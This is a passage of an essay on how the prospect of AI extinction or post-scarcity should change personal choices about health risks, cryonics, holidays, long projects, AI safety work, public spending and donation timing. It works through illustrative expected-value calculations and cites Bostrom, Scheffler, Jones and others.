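If about seventy years were enough for anyone, the young would have even more reason to want a delay, because an early launch could deprive them of years they still need. The old would have little to lose from a launch, and the best date for society would move considerably later. Bostrom rejects this "full cup" view, arguing that extra years seem unattractive now because illness and loneliness so often accompany old age. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would trade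 at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. Those patients valued living past seventy, but the study doesn't show whether anyone would want to live to seven hundred.

### Objections to the timing model

Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom ignores future generations and counts people's wellbeing instead of what they want. He thinks most people would refuse a 1,000-year life if it came with even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030. In his view, nobody should take such a risk on humanity's behalf without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom replied to similar criticism that he doesn't endorse the perspective as a complete view, but that it may be part of a more plausible one.

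A small concern for later generations changes the results a lot. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* assumed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might live after them. With a starting risk of 20% and the same rate of safety progress as in the table, the best delay rose from 8 months to 11 years, and people could still expect to live about 1,000 years. The commenter also noted that Bostrom's simplest formula treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97% of people, although humanity could recover from the second. Bostrom replied that the 97% limit shows only whether life expectancy would rise, and that he never meant it as an acceptable risk.

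These are strong objections to using the model to set policy, but they don't apply to someone who quits smoking to live longer. Unlike building superintelligence early, protecting one's own health improves the chance of a long life without endangering others or changing the probability of extinction. As in Bostrom's model, how much a person loses by dying early depends on how likely a good outcome is, how long and how good life would then be, and how much the person discounts that future life.

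Other objections do affect health choices. Bostrom agreed with a critic that the figure of 1,400 years was somewhat arbitrary, and the 1,000 years in this example is no better founded. If the post-scarcity outcome gave people only 200 years, the total would fall from 325 years to 85, about twice an ordinary life instead of eight times. Another critic asked why everyone should get the longer life, since the rich might keep the treatments for themselves. If they did so in the unequal outcome, a person wealthy enough to pay could expect 517 years. Others feared a fate worse than death. If a year of misery is as bad as an ordinary year is good, a 1% chance of 1,000 years of misery would take only about 10 years off the total. It would take off much more for someone who gives suffering more weight.

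### Dangerous sports and strict regimes

The higher value of survival applies most directly to risks that could kill a person before a singularity. *The rules of effective altruism* puts the chance of dying from hang gliding at 1 in 125,000. That is an expected loss of about 2 hours and 50 minutes for someone with 40 ordinary years left, and almost 23 hours for someone with 325 expected years left. Someone who counts every year equally, and would trade three hours of life for a flight but not 23, should therefore give up the sport if they expect the longer life. At a 3% discount rate, a singularity raises the expected loss by only 7%, which would change few people's minds.

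Ordinary habits may offer larger gains. *Singularity Survival Guide* lists car and pedestrian accidents first among the risks to reduce. *How to survive until AGI* ranks precautions by micromorts, each a one-in-a-million chance of death, and assumes that artificial general intelligence is less than 20 years away. Its main advice to young people is never to take hard drugs, which it estimates adds tens of thousands of micromorts a year. At 20,000 micromorts, a year of use takes 0.8 years from someone with 40 expected years left, which is already enough reason to avoid these drugs, and 6.5 years from someone with 325.

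The entrepreneur Bryan Johnson, whose slogan is "Don't Die", goes much further. According to *Is longevity dead?* (Pitcher, 2026), he has been taking more than 100 pills a day and eating his boiled vegetables and nutty pudding before 11 a.m. He told the podcast Bankless that the most practical question for an intelligent species is what to do when it creates superintelligence. In July 2026 he wondered publicly whether he had taken longevity too far.

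Whether such a regime is worthwhile depends mainly on how much weight a person gives to distant years. Suppose it makes life 10% less enjoyable for ten years, a loss equal to one year's enjoyment, and its only benefit is a better chance of surviving that decade. If distant years count as much as near ones, the regime is worthwhile if it raises that chance by about 0.3 percentage points. At a 3% annual discount rate, it would have to raise it by 4 or 5 points. A healthy person of 40 usually can't gain that much, because their whole risk of dying within ten years is smaller.

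A higher risk of extinction weakens the case for all these precautions. In *How would how I want to spend my life change*, awestover argues that people who expect humanity to end soon should be less willing to accept pain now for vague later benefits. Suppose the future had the button's odds: a 60% chance of extinction after ten years, a 15% chance of living 1,000 more years and a 25% chance of living 40 more. If every year counted equally, surviving today would still be worth about four times as much as in an ordinary world. At a 3% discount rate, it would be worth 31% less than in an ordinary world.

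### Smoking and screening

Smoking differs from hang gliding because most of its harm comes decades later. Suppose smoking takes 10 years off an ordinary life, and extinction or post-scarcity, if either happens, would arrive within 10 years. Extinction would remove the years that the smoker was going to lose anyway, and medicine in the post-scarcity outcome might repair the damage. If it can, the late harm matters only in the unequal and ordinary outcomes, and the expected loss falls from 10 years to 6.

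However, a smoker who dies early would lose far more, since they might miss the post-scarcity outcome. If all future years count equally, a singularity strengthens the case for quitting when smoking has more than about a 1.4% chance of killing the person within those ten years. An older smoker is more likely to exceed that threshold than a young one. At a 3% discount rate, no realistic chance of death is high enough, so a singularity weakens the case at any age. But an expected loss of six years is still a very good reason to quit, and a smoker who counts on a future cure will need it most if there is no singularity.

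The value of medical screening depends on timing in the same way. Suppose a test prevents one death per 10,000 people tested, and that death would have come in five years. If all years count equally, the test gives each person about 1.3 expected days in an ordinary world and 12 days with the four outcomes. At a 3% discount rate, including the four outcomes raises its value by only 9%. If the test instead finds a slow disease that would kill in 30 years, and a post-scarcity world could cure it anyway, its value falls to 60% of the ordinary figure. Screening can also cause false alarms and unnecessary operations. An operation with a small risk of death now, done to prevent a death decades away, becomes less attractive if a singularity may come in between.

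*How to survive until AGI* notes that as people age, chronic illness makes up more of their risk of death and accidents make up less. Older people who hope to reach a singularity therefore have more to gain from screening and treatment, while the young gain more from driving carefully.

### Cryonics

Cryonics means preserving a person's body or brain at very low temperatures after death, in the hope that later technology can revive them. *How to survive until AGI* argues that cryonics matters almost only in utopian worlds, because someone must be both able and willing to revive the dead.

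Suppose preservation and revival together have a 5% chance of working if the world reaches post-scarcity. If post-scarcity arrives in ten years, and a person has a 5% chance of dying first, cryonics adds 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 990 years, or about nine months. At a 3% discount rate, it adds about a week.

Cryonics adds more in the ordinary outcome, where the person will certainly die but their preserved body could be kept until revival is possible. If half of ordinary futures become post-scarcity 20 years after the person's death, cryonics adds 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 10 years if all years count equally, or three weeks if future years are discounted at 3% a year. Cryonics is therefore worth more to people who are old, or who expect a singularity to come late, than to a healthy young person who expects one within a decade.

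If the fees for cryonics reduced a person's enjoyment by 1% for 40 years, and future years counted as much as present ones, cryonics would be worth buying as long as revival had at least a 0.2% chance of working. At a 3% discount rate, the chance would need to be about 15%. Nobody has good evidence that the chance reaches either figure, because nobody has ever revived a preserved person.

Several commenters on Bostrom's paper complained that he left out cryonics, which offers a chance of a very long life without endangering everyone else. If it worked, fewer people would die for good while superintelligence was delayed. Bostrom replied that current methods may already preserve people well enough, and may have done so for decades, yet hardly anyone has signed up. He thinks one reason is that a revived person would be cut off from the society they knew. Someone who expects to enjoy life after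 revival only half as much as they otherwise would needs revival to be twice as likely before the fees are worth paying.

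## Enjoying life now and starting long projects

A strict health regime gives up enjoyment now for a better chance of a long future. A holiday brings its benefit early, so the irrelevance argument is no reason to skip one and might even be a reason to take one soon. But some pleasures can wait, and whether to delay them depends on which of the two extremes is more likely.

### A trip that can wait

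Suppose a person wants to take an expensive trip once in their life. The trip is worth 5 units of enjoyment, and paying for it means giving up other pleasures worth 3. If they go now, they gain 2 whatever happens later. If they wait until the outcome is clear, they gain nothing in the extinction outcome and the full 5 in the post-scarcity outcome, where the money no longer matters.

| Outcome | Probability | Go now | Wait |
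|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 10% | 2 | 0 |
| Post-scarcity | 30% | 2 | 5 |
| Unequal | 20% | 2 | 2 |
| Ordinary | 40% | 2 | 2 |
| Expected value | | 2.0 | 2.7 |

Waiting is better here. If the probabilities were swapped, with extinction at 30% and post-scarcity at 10%, waiting would be worth only 1.7, and the person should go now. For a pension, the same swap would not affect the decision, because savings are useless after either extinction or post-scarcity.

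Someone who postpones a trip saves its cost if post-scarcity arrives, but loses its net value if humanity goes extinct. With the illustrative probabilities, enjoying something now is therefore the better choice if it is worth more than four times what it costs. Dinner with an old friend easily passes that test, but a world cruise may not.

The result also depends on where the money comes from. If the traveller would otherwise save it for old age, spending it hurts only in the unequal and ordinary outcomes. Going now is then worth 5 − 0.6 × 3 = 3.2, while waiting is still worth 2.7, so the hope of abundance is no longer a reason to delay. But waiting can be better for someone who might badly need the money if wages disappear, because they can still cancel the trip. This is the case if a saved dollar matters more than 2.5 times as much in the unequal outcome as in the ordinary one.

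Several other things favour going now. A person who can travel twice doesn't have to choose, and going now is the better plan if a second trip in the post-scarcity outcome is worth at least about 2.3. At a discount rate of 3% and a wait of ten years, the value of waiting falls from 2.7 to 2.0, which removes its advantage. Going now is also better if the chance of missing the opportunity for ordinary reasons is more than 26% in every outcome. For example, taking a last holiday with an 85-year-old grandparent now is better than waiting ten years for cheaper flights.

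### Living only for today

Zvi Mowshowitz holds that normal life is worth living even for someone who thinks doom is very likely to come fairly soon. His warning against living as if there were no tomorrow, mentioned under retirement saving, is part of this broader claim.

His case rests partly on expected value, since an ordinary future may still come, and partly on psychology. He expects the pleasure of living for today to fade, and he believes that living this way makes people dread the future and lose the ability to relate to others.

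Whether living for today is worthwhile depends heavily on psychology, specifically on how long the extra enjoyment lasts. Suppose it adds 2 units of enjoyment in the first year only, but damage to the person's finances, work and friendships takes away half a unit in each of the next 29 years, unless extinction or post-scarcity comes first. For someone who sees a 50% chance of either outcome within ten years, the expected loss is about 6 units, three times the gain. The gain exceeds the expected loss only if the yearly chance of either outcome is above 20%. But if the extra 2 units came every year, they would outweigh the damage however high or low that chance was.

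Mowshowitz supports the claim that the pleasure fades with anecdotes and his own expectations, not studies. He doubts that his daily life would be better for long, and adds that people differ. He also cites Cate Hall's past behaviour as a warning and mentions Astrid Wilde's report of dozens of similar cases. Hall now admits that the beliefs behind that behaviour made little physical sense, and Mowshowitz thinks people in a social circle had picked them up from one another.

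These cases are better evidence about wrong forecasts than about pleasure. People who make choices they can't undo because they expect a catastrophe will regret them if it never comes, even if they enjoyed every day until then. The pleasure still plausibly fades, since people get used to treats they repeat, and many of the best ones require friends who still have to work. How fast it fades probably varies a lot.

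In *Raising children on the eve of AI*, Julia Wise wants her family to live "more grasshopper, less ant", with more hugs and more fun within a normal routine. The phrase refers to the fable in which the ant stores food for winter while the grasshopper enjoys the summer. She also quotes C. S. Lewis, who hoped in 1948 that if an atomic bomb came, people would be doing "sensible and human things" such as teaching, listening to music, bathing the children and playing tennis. One commenter suspected that survivors of the atomic bombings might find Lewis's view badly oversimplified.

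Lewis's examples also differ in how much their value depends on the future. A game of tennis can be worth playing whatever happens afterwards, but teachers usually hope that their pupils will live to use what they learn.

### Projects that need time

A book, a research programme or a craft can take years before its benefits outweigh the effort. Extinction may cut it short, and post-scarcity may make the result unnecessary. Suppose each year of work on a book leaves the writer 1 unit worse off, after counting any enjoyment, and the finished book brings 10 units of benefit. If the book takes five years, its net value is 5 units in a world certain to stay ordinary. If extinction or post-scarcity would make the book worthless, and the writer would stop work at once, the book is worth starting as long as the combined yearly chance of the two is below about 19%.

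A twenty-year work that brings 40 has the same ratio of benefit to sacrifice, but is worth starting only if the hazard is below about 6%. The writer can restore the higher limit by dividing the work into four books that each stand alone. If they enjoy the writing enough to make up for what they sacrifice, the work is worth starting at any hazard. A fixed 20-year planning limit, like the one proposed for retirement, is therefore too long for some projects and too short for others.

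The calculation assumes that a writer can enjoy the work whatever happens afterwards. In *The Afterlife*, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2012) doubts that people's sense of what is worth doing depends so little on the future. He uses "afterlife" to mean the continued lives of other people after one's own death. He asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan but an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after they die.

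Scheffler thinks few people would be indifferent, even though the asteroid wouldn't shorten their own lives by a day. Many would also lose interest in what they were doing. Cancer research is especially vulnerable because success may be far off and its value lies in helping many people over a long time. Art and scholarship might suffer too, since they usually have an imagined audience. People who work to keep a tradition or a community alive would know they were going to fail, and fewer people would want children. The pursuit of comfort and pleasure seems least at risk.

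The asteroid also kills the reader's family and friends, and those deaths alone might explain the reaction. Scheffler therefore turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no human has been born for over twenty-five years. Nobody dies early, but everyone knows that the last generation is already alive. James describes apathy and despair so widespread that even sex loses its appeal. Scheffler finds this broadly plausible and concludes that, in some respects, people care more about strangers being born in the future than about their own survival.

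A simpler explanation is that the last generation would have nobody to look after it in old age. Scheffler accepts that this would cause some of the distress, but thinks people would still regard the end of humanity as a catastrophe even if robots could provide all their care. That seems right, although it doesn't show that people would stop enjoying music or food.

He also allows for exceptions. People would still want relief from severe pain, and friendship would probably remain important, though friends who had lost their other interests might have less to share. The effect on games is harder to predict. Monopoly players care about putting a hotel on a square while knowing that it doesn't really matter, so the end of humanity gives them no reason to care less. But part of the appeal of games may be relief from things that do matter, and people who had lost those things might no longer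 want it.

If Scheffler is right, Mowshowitz can explain why living for today feels hollow. Present pleasures may depend on a background belief that life will go on, so people who are sure of doom would be the least able to enjoy their last years. But this is a conjecture supported by a novel, and Scheffler says that guesses about how people would react may be unreliable and can't be verified.

### Would the last generation be right to despair?

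People who lost confidence in their activities might be mistaken. Scheffler distinguishes between things mattering less to people and things actually being worth less. He thinks a search for a cancer cure would clearly be worth less, but he is less certain about intellectual work. A historian who abandoned a study of Bulgarian military history might be making an error, or might have discovered that its value had always depended on humanity continuing.

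Susan Wolf's reply concerns what people ought to feel. According to a review of Scheffler's later book, *Death and the Afterlife*, she accepts that the approaching end would disorient people at first, but sees no good reason why they shouldn't eventually "snap out of it". They could still create beauty, gain wisdom and help one another. Her argument is persuasive for nursing, friendship and much of art, which can benefit people already alive, but much less so for developing a cure that would be ready only after the last patient had died.

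Scheffler and Wolf both discuss Alvy Singer, the boy in Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall* who refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. The joke works because that day is billions of years away. Scheffler thinks Alvy might have a point if the end were due soon after his natural death, but Wolf thinks Alvy would still have time and reason to do some useful homework.

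In an essay on the absurd, Thomas Nagel responds to the more general idea that nothing people do now will matter in a million years. He argues that if this is so, then by the same token nothing that will be true in a million years matters now, including the fact that today's actions will no longer matter then. It wouldn't help if they did still matter then, because if mattering now isn't enough to give them a point, it is hard to see how mattering much later could. So whether someone is happy or miserable today can't become unimportant just because a lot of time will pass.

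Nagel's argument works against a person who gives up a friendship because everyone will be dead eventually. It doesn't show that cancer research would still matter if an asteroid were about to wipe out humanity. That research would fail because the patients it was meant to help would never exist, which has nothing to do with distance in time. A near end can make a goal pointless if the goal needs a future, but it doesn't take away the value of things that are good without one.

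The people in Scheffler's examples are also certain that humanity will end. With the illustrative probabilities, the risk of extinction lowers the expected value of a cure due in 30 years by only a tenth. The chance of post-scarcity could lower it by three times as much, because machines might find the cure first.

### When nobody needs the work

In the post-scarcity outcome, humanity has a future but may not need anyone's help with it. In *Deep Utopia*, Nick Bostrom describes a "post-instrumental" condition in which nothing practical depends on human effort. *Book Review*, a blog post about the book, explains that most earlier utopias were less extreme: they still had problems such as scarcity or disease but handled them better.

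Hammerton's (2024) review of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* explains the book's distinction between shallow and deep redundancy. In shallow redundancy, machines do people's jobs, and people can adapt by developing a culture of leisure that teaches them to enjoy hobbies, conversation, nature and the arts. Deep redundancy also removes the practical reasons for improving oneself. For example, tiny robots could keep a person fit while they slept, and brain editing could give them a new skill without study.

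Bostrom is nevertheless optimistic. Life in such a world could contain far more intense pleasure and beauty than life now, which might make up for any loss of meaning. An AI could also give people what he calls "artificial purpose" by setting them tasks that fully engage their abilities. A climber might take on a route that machines designed to be barely possible, even though a machine could carry them to the top.

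Such tasks resemble the games Scheffler discusses, and his doubt applies to them too. If people enjoy games partly as a rest from things that matter, games might lose some of their appeal when nothing else requires effort. But plenty of people play seriously without needing to escape a burdensome life, and a hard climb can be satisfying even when there is a cable car. Artificial purpose will probably be enough for some people, but designed challenges can't give people who want to be needed what they are missing.

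That loss is serious according to one leading theory of meaning, by the philosopher Thaddeus Metz. In his view, a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that produces value, which people could no longer do if their efforts were entirely redundant. Bostrom asks why it isn't enough to be a virtuous person who loves and appreciates the good things that exist. Hammerton considers this a plausible alternative, but points out that Bostrom doesn't systematically defend it against competing theories or explain how to weigh extra pleasure against lost meaning.

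Responding to Scheffler in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, Metz (2016) argues that people have reason to care about humanity's future because they are attached to it, not because they contribute to it. If so, humanity's future could still matter to people in a post-instrumental world, even though they did nothing useful for later generations and lost the satisfaction of helping them.

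Learning the cello now can still be worthwhile. Suppose brain editing will let anyone play perfectly in ten years. A person who enjoys practising and starts now will have had ten years of music that they would have missed by waiting. For a person who hates practising and only wants to be able to play, waiting has the same advantage as it does for the expensive trip, but also the same risk, since the easy method may never come. Even in the post-scarcity outcome, which requires only that everyone gets all they need, people may still have to learn the cello by practising.

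The table separates the kinds of worth that an activity begun now can have.

| What makes the activity worthwhile | Extinction | Post-scarcity | Unequal or ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment and company along the way | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Help already given to someone in need | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| A skill the person goes on using for pleasure | Ends | Remains | Remains |
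| A finished result that people need later | Lost | Lost if machines provide it anyway | Mostly remains |
| Being someone whose future efforts others need | Ends | Largely lost | Weaker in the unequal outcome |
| A bond with people who will live later | Lost | Remains | Remains |

"Mostly" allows for work done to earn a wage, which may fail in the unequal outcome even if the result is good. The entries under extinction depend on the assumption, suggested by Nagel's argument, that a good experience stays good when nobody is left to remember it. Scheffler conjectures, however, that people who feel certain extinction is coming may enjoy less in the meantime. This gives someone who puts the risk at 10% only a weak reason to abandon a book they like writing, but it may give someone who puts it at 90% a good reason to choose work whose benefits they can see this year.

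## Trying to change which outcome comes

Saving for a pension or taking a holiday doesn't change the probabilities of the four outcomes. People who work on AI safety, donate to it or campaign for new laws hope to change those probabilities, although the irrelevance argument assumes that one person can't. The greater the difference in value between extinction and post-scarcity, the more valuable it is to make extinction less likely and post-scarcity more likely.

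### One cent or $80 million

Suppose someone's effort lowers the risk of extinction by one in a billion. US agencies value an average American's life at about $10 million when they set safety policy, according to Charles Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). This "value of a statistical life" applies to small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

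At this rate, the effort is worth one cent to the person who makes it, or 11 cents if they also count ten relatives, so self-interest gives them almost no reason to act. Across eight billion people, the effort saves eight lives in expectation, which is worth $80 million, so someone who cares about everybody may have a strong reason to make it.

The $10 million covers only an ordinary remaining life. In the example used for health decisions, a person had 10 years left if extinction came, 40 in an ordinary future and 1,000 in a post-scarcity one. Moving a one-in-a-billion chance from extinction to the ordinary outcome adds about one second to each person's expected life, while moving it to post-scarcity adds 31 seconds. Across eight billion people, those gains total 240 years and 7,920 years.

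Whether the effort is worthwhile also depends on what else the person could do. In Persuasion's *William MacAskill*, the philosopher says a few thousand dollars can save a child's life. At $5,000 each, saving eight lives costs $40,000. If the effort costs more than that in money or lost earnings, donating the money would save more people who are alive today. The hope of very long lives doesn't reverse this comparison, because a child saved now might also reach post-scarcity. Counting future generations could reverse it, since extinction would prevent all of them from existing.

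### How large is one person's effect?

Nobody has measured how much one person can lower the risk, so the available figures come from combining guesses. *The impact you might have working on AI safety* uses five: when AGI will arrive, how it would go by default, how long alignment research will take, how large a part the person's organisation plays in that research, and how much the person helps the organisation. If a calculation multiplies five guesses and each is three times too high, the result is 243 times too high.

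*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, a LessWrong post from April 2026, shows how much such estimates can vary. In its low estimate, 10,000 researchers work for 20 years and have a 1% chance of lowering the risk by one percentage point. In its middle estimate, 2,500 researchers work for five years and have a 50% chance of lowering it by five percentage points. If every researcher contributes equally, lowering the risk by one in a billion takes one researcher about two years in the low estimate and about an hour in the middle one.

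An equal share probably overstates what a newcomer adds. A commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* pointed out that 500 researchers would have much more than half the chance of success that 1,000 would have, so the next person adds less than the average. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* assumes that each new researcher helps less than the one before. By its formula, one more career lowers the risk by 49 in a million if the field has 350 people, but by only about 5 in a million if it has 3,500. The post describes its models as "extremely naive and simple", and they assume a risk above 20%, more than twice the illustrative figure.

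A person who takes a job may also displace someone who would have done it almost as well. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* accounts for this and still estimates that an early-career researcher's work is worth as much as donating a few million dollars a year to highly effective charities. Its author considers the inputs very conservative, but endorses the post only as a demonstration of what one set of sceptical assumptions implies.

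Trying to lower the risk can also raise it. A safety researcher may help an AI company release stronger systems sooner, and a clumsy campaign may turn politicians against sensible rules. Suppose an effort has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by one in a billion and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected reduction is then one in five billion, worth $16 million instead of $80 million. If the possible harm is one and a half times the possible benefit, the expected value falls to zero.

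### How much society should spend

Jones's paper asks how much a whole society should give up to make extinction by AI less likely. In his model, a typical person has an income of 1, spends a share *s* of it on reducing the risk and consumes the rest. After about ten years, either AI kills everyone or the danger has passed. The person chooses the *s* that makes this sum as large as possible:

*u*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *d*(*s*)) × *V*

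Here *u* is the wellbeing from consumption, *d*(*s*) is the risk that remains after spending *s*, and *V* is the discounted value of life after the danger. At the best *s*, the wellbeing lost by spending one more dollar equals the wellbeing gained from a higher chance of survival.

In the model, the baseline risk is 1%, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. A life is worth 180 years of average consumption, gamma is 2, and future generations are given no weight. Under these assumptions, the optimal policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

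| Change to the baseline | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Future generations have a modest weight | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model ten million times with values drawn at random, including risks between 0 and 2%. The average answer was 8.1% of GDP. About two thirds of the runs gave at least 1%, which is more than $310 billion a year for the United States, according to Gilson (2026). A third gave zero, because the risk was very low or spending did too little to reduce it. Jones compares this with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP while limiting deaths from it, though he doesn't claim this was the right amount.

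The baseline answer looks too high by the model's own figures. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP and lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point. The model values a life at about 120 years of consumption after discounting, so that reduction is worth only about 0.4 years of consumption. The equation seems to use ten years of spending to calculate the fall in risk, but only one year to calculate the cost.

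If the cost counts in all ten years, the best amount in the baseline is zero, and a selfish society should start spending only when the risk is above about 2.4%. At a risk of 10% within the decade, the best share is again about 16%. At a risk of 1%, it is about 5% if future generations get the modest weight Jones gives them. The case for spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year therefore still holds, but only if the risk is well above 1% or society has some concern for people not yet born.

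Other economic work supports large public spending. *The Economics of p(doom)* presents a model in which even a low probability of catastrophe justifies very large investments in safety, and in some cases people would prefer not to develop the technology at all. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies much more government spending to prevent catastrophes. They don't think democratic governments can rely on appeals to the distant future, because these would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today.

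Even if society should spend a large share of its income on reducing the risk, it doesn't follow that one person should contribute the same share. In Jones's baseline, a year's US GDP, about $31 trillion, removes a quarter of a percentage point of risk. At that rate, a gift of $1,000 lowers the risk by about one in 12 trillion, which is worth less than a ten-thousandth of a cent to the giver and about $6,500 to the world. The cost per expected life saved is about $1.6 million, compared with MacAskill's figure of a few thousand dollars. A government that valued every life in the world at $10 million should still pay, but a donor who wants to save as many living people as possible should give elsewhere. That conclusion could change because the first few million dollars in a neglected field quite likely do far more good than the average dollar of a $31 trillion programme.

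Society can also do things that no individual can do alone. Jones told Gilson that AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each expects the others to race ahead whether or not it slows down. He suggests a tax on AI chips to pay for safety research, and international agreements like those on nuclear weapons. Someone who doesn't give 1% of their own income to safety research can still have good reason to campaign for such a tax, since it would make everyone pay.

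### Giving while money can still help

A donor who can't do much about AI may still wonder when to give. *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* (ScienceMon, 2025) applies the irrelevance argument to charity. The writer, a biologist in their thirties who has pledged part of their income to charity, sees both extreme outcomes as reasons to give generously to global health now, because a gift in 2040 would do little good after either one.

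Giving now is a better use of the argument than most, because the benefit comes early. But the argument applies only if money would lose its usefulness faster than it grows. If a donor can earn 5% a year above inflation, waiting is better as long as the yearly chance of extinction or post-scarcity is below 4.8%. The illustrative probabilities imply a yearly chance of about 1.7%, which favors waiting. Giving now can still be better if the recipients' gains grow over time, as when a healthy child stays in school, or if the donor might lose the will to give.

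Caleb Maresca replied that more than two outcomes are possible. Billions of people without savings might lose their jobs, and a donor who had kept their capital could then help more of them. This is the unequal outcome again, and the same threshold applies as for savings. If a donated dollar does at least three times as much good in that outcome as in the ordinary one, any investment return favours waiting to donate. Maresca also pointed out that AI could go well for people and still leave animals in need of help.

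Tristan Cook thinks capital will probably be useless after superintelligence arrives, and favours giving faster. In *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending decisions*, he distinguishes gifts that help at once, such as pain relief, from gifts that help for years, such as education. Suppose education brings 1 unit of benefit a year for 20 years and pain relief brings 5 units at once. Pain relief does more good only if the yearly chance of either extreme outcome exceeds about 20%. Expecting a singularity within a few decades is therefore a poor reason to abandon slower projects.

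Donors can also prepare for faster change within their own field. Chris_Conrad (2026), in *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are*, gives the example of cultivated meat. If AI soon solves the scientific problems, regulation may become the main obstacle, so a donor might start funding work on regulation now. One reader found it strange to expect AGI so soon and not consider moving to AI work. Conrad agreed that donors should consider it, but thinks many are more useful in the field they know.

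The timing is different for gifts meant to influence AI itself. MichaelDickens (2026), in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, assumes that his money stops mattering after the singularity and that he wants to give an equal amount each year until then. If the singularity is equally likely to come in five years or ten, he should give 15% of his fund in each of the first five years and 5% in each of the next five. If the median time to the singularity is seven years, under his model he should give about 20% in the first year and less later. He leaves out investment returns, and one commenter objected that AI shares might grow very fast.

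In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, MacAskill and Tom Davidson discuss investment returns of 10 to 100 times. They argue that most philanthropic money should be spent while AI is rapidly improving, when AI workers could replace scarce staff. Carol N (2026), in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, reports MacAskill's draft estimate that a large donor might give 5% of their budget before the end of 2029, and proposes 30–50% instead. Other donors already hold AI shares, so their money will grow too. A billion dollars might be half of this year's funding, but if every fortune grows tenfold, it would become $10 billion and could be about 1% of a trillion-dollar total.

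Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in a comment on that post, thinks waiting to give is a serious mistake because by then people will either have lost control or have plenty of funding. His objection is persuasive for work that must be done before dangerous systems exist. Carol N traces part of the disagreement to MacAskill's belief that futures in which humanity survives could still differ enormously in value. MacAskill and Davidson themselves consider the case for waiting much weaker for small donors, so most people don't need to settle this dispute before giving.

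### Better and worse futures for survivors

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, defends that belief. It argues against Nick Bostrom's rule of thumb that people who want to do the most good impartially should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The rule works best if every future is either nearly worthless or nearly as good as possible, because avoiding catastrophe is then almost the only way to improve the future.

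The paper divides the value of an action into two parts. Let *P*₀ and *P*₁ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe without and with the action, and *K*₀ and *K*₁ the average value of the future if humanity avoids it. Then

value = (*P*₁ − *P*₀) × *K*₀ + *P*₁ × (*K*₁ − *K*₀)

The first part comes from making catastrophe less likely, and the second from making the surviving world better. Suppose a strong world government would lower the risk of extinction from 1% to zero but make the future permanently 5% worse. If *K*₀ is 100, the first part is +1 and the second is −5. Creating the government would follow Bostrom's rule, but it would lower expected value from 99 to 95.

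One defence of the rule is that any reasonably good civilisation will eventually become nearly ideal. The paper answers that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid learning it. Another defence is that value has an upper limit, and most surviving civilisations will come close to it. But there seems to be no limit to how bad a world can be, since a hell with ten times as many victims is much worse. Surviving worlds could therefore still differ greatly in value.

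A third possibility is that the best use of resources is thousands of times better than typical uses, which would make anything short of a nearly ideal future almost worthless by comparison. The paper leaves open whether this is true, but notes that different groups may divide the resources among themselves. If a tenth goes to people who use it in the best way, the future has about a tenth of its possible value, and raising their share to 11% is a real improvement. This seems to be the paper's best argument, because it doesn't require anyone to know which theory of value is right.

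The improvement must also last. The paper suggests that advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely by copying itself and checking the copies against the original. Groups that settle different star systems might also be able to defend them forever. According to the paper, a permanent arrangement of some kind is at least as likely this century as extinction. Nobody has seen either mechanism work, so this is the most speculative part of the case. If such changes fade after a few centuries, preventing extinction becomes more important by comparison.

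Permanence matters less to someone who counts only people now alive. In the health example, moving a one-in-a-billion chance from the unequal outcome to post-scarcity adds 960 years multiplied by that chance. Moving the same chance away from extinction, while leaving the relative odds of the other three outcomes unchanged, adds only about 350 years multiplied by that chance. By these numbers, the shift to post-scarcity is worth nearly three times as much as an equal reduction in the risk of extinction. Bostrom might also count the unequal outcome as an existential catastrophe, because the loss is so large and permanent, so his rule differs from the paper more on smaller improvements.

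The paper gives people without technical skills more kinds of useful work to choose from. It mentions preventing any one country or company from dominating AI, making major treaties expire unless governments renew them, and delaying claims to resources in space. Scott Alexander's call to aim at more than wealth could also lead people to such work. But one person's effect on a constitution or a treaty is as hard to estimate as their effect on the risk of extinction.

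### Tiny chances of vast value

A rule of ignoring tiny chances has strange results. Suppose a water treatment lowers the risk of death by one in ten million for each of 100 million people. Nobody would notice the difference, yet the treatment saves ten lives. This counts against the objection that a one-in-a-billion chance is too small to organise a life around, however much is at stake.

A person may reasonably care that the water treatment will almost certainly save someone, while an effort against extinction will almost certainly change nothing. But large projects are made up of small contributions. If 10,000 people together have a 1% chance of preventing a catastrophe, each contributes about a one-in-a-million chance. If they all dismissed a chance that small, nobody would attempt the project.

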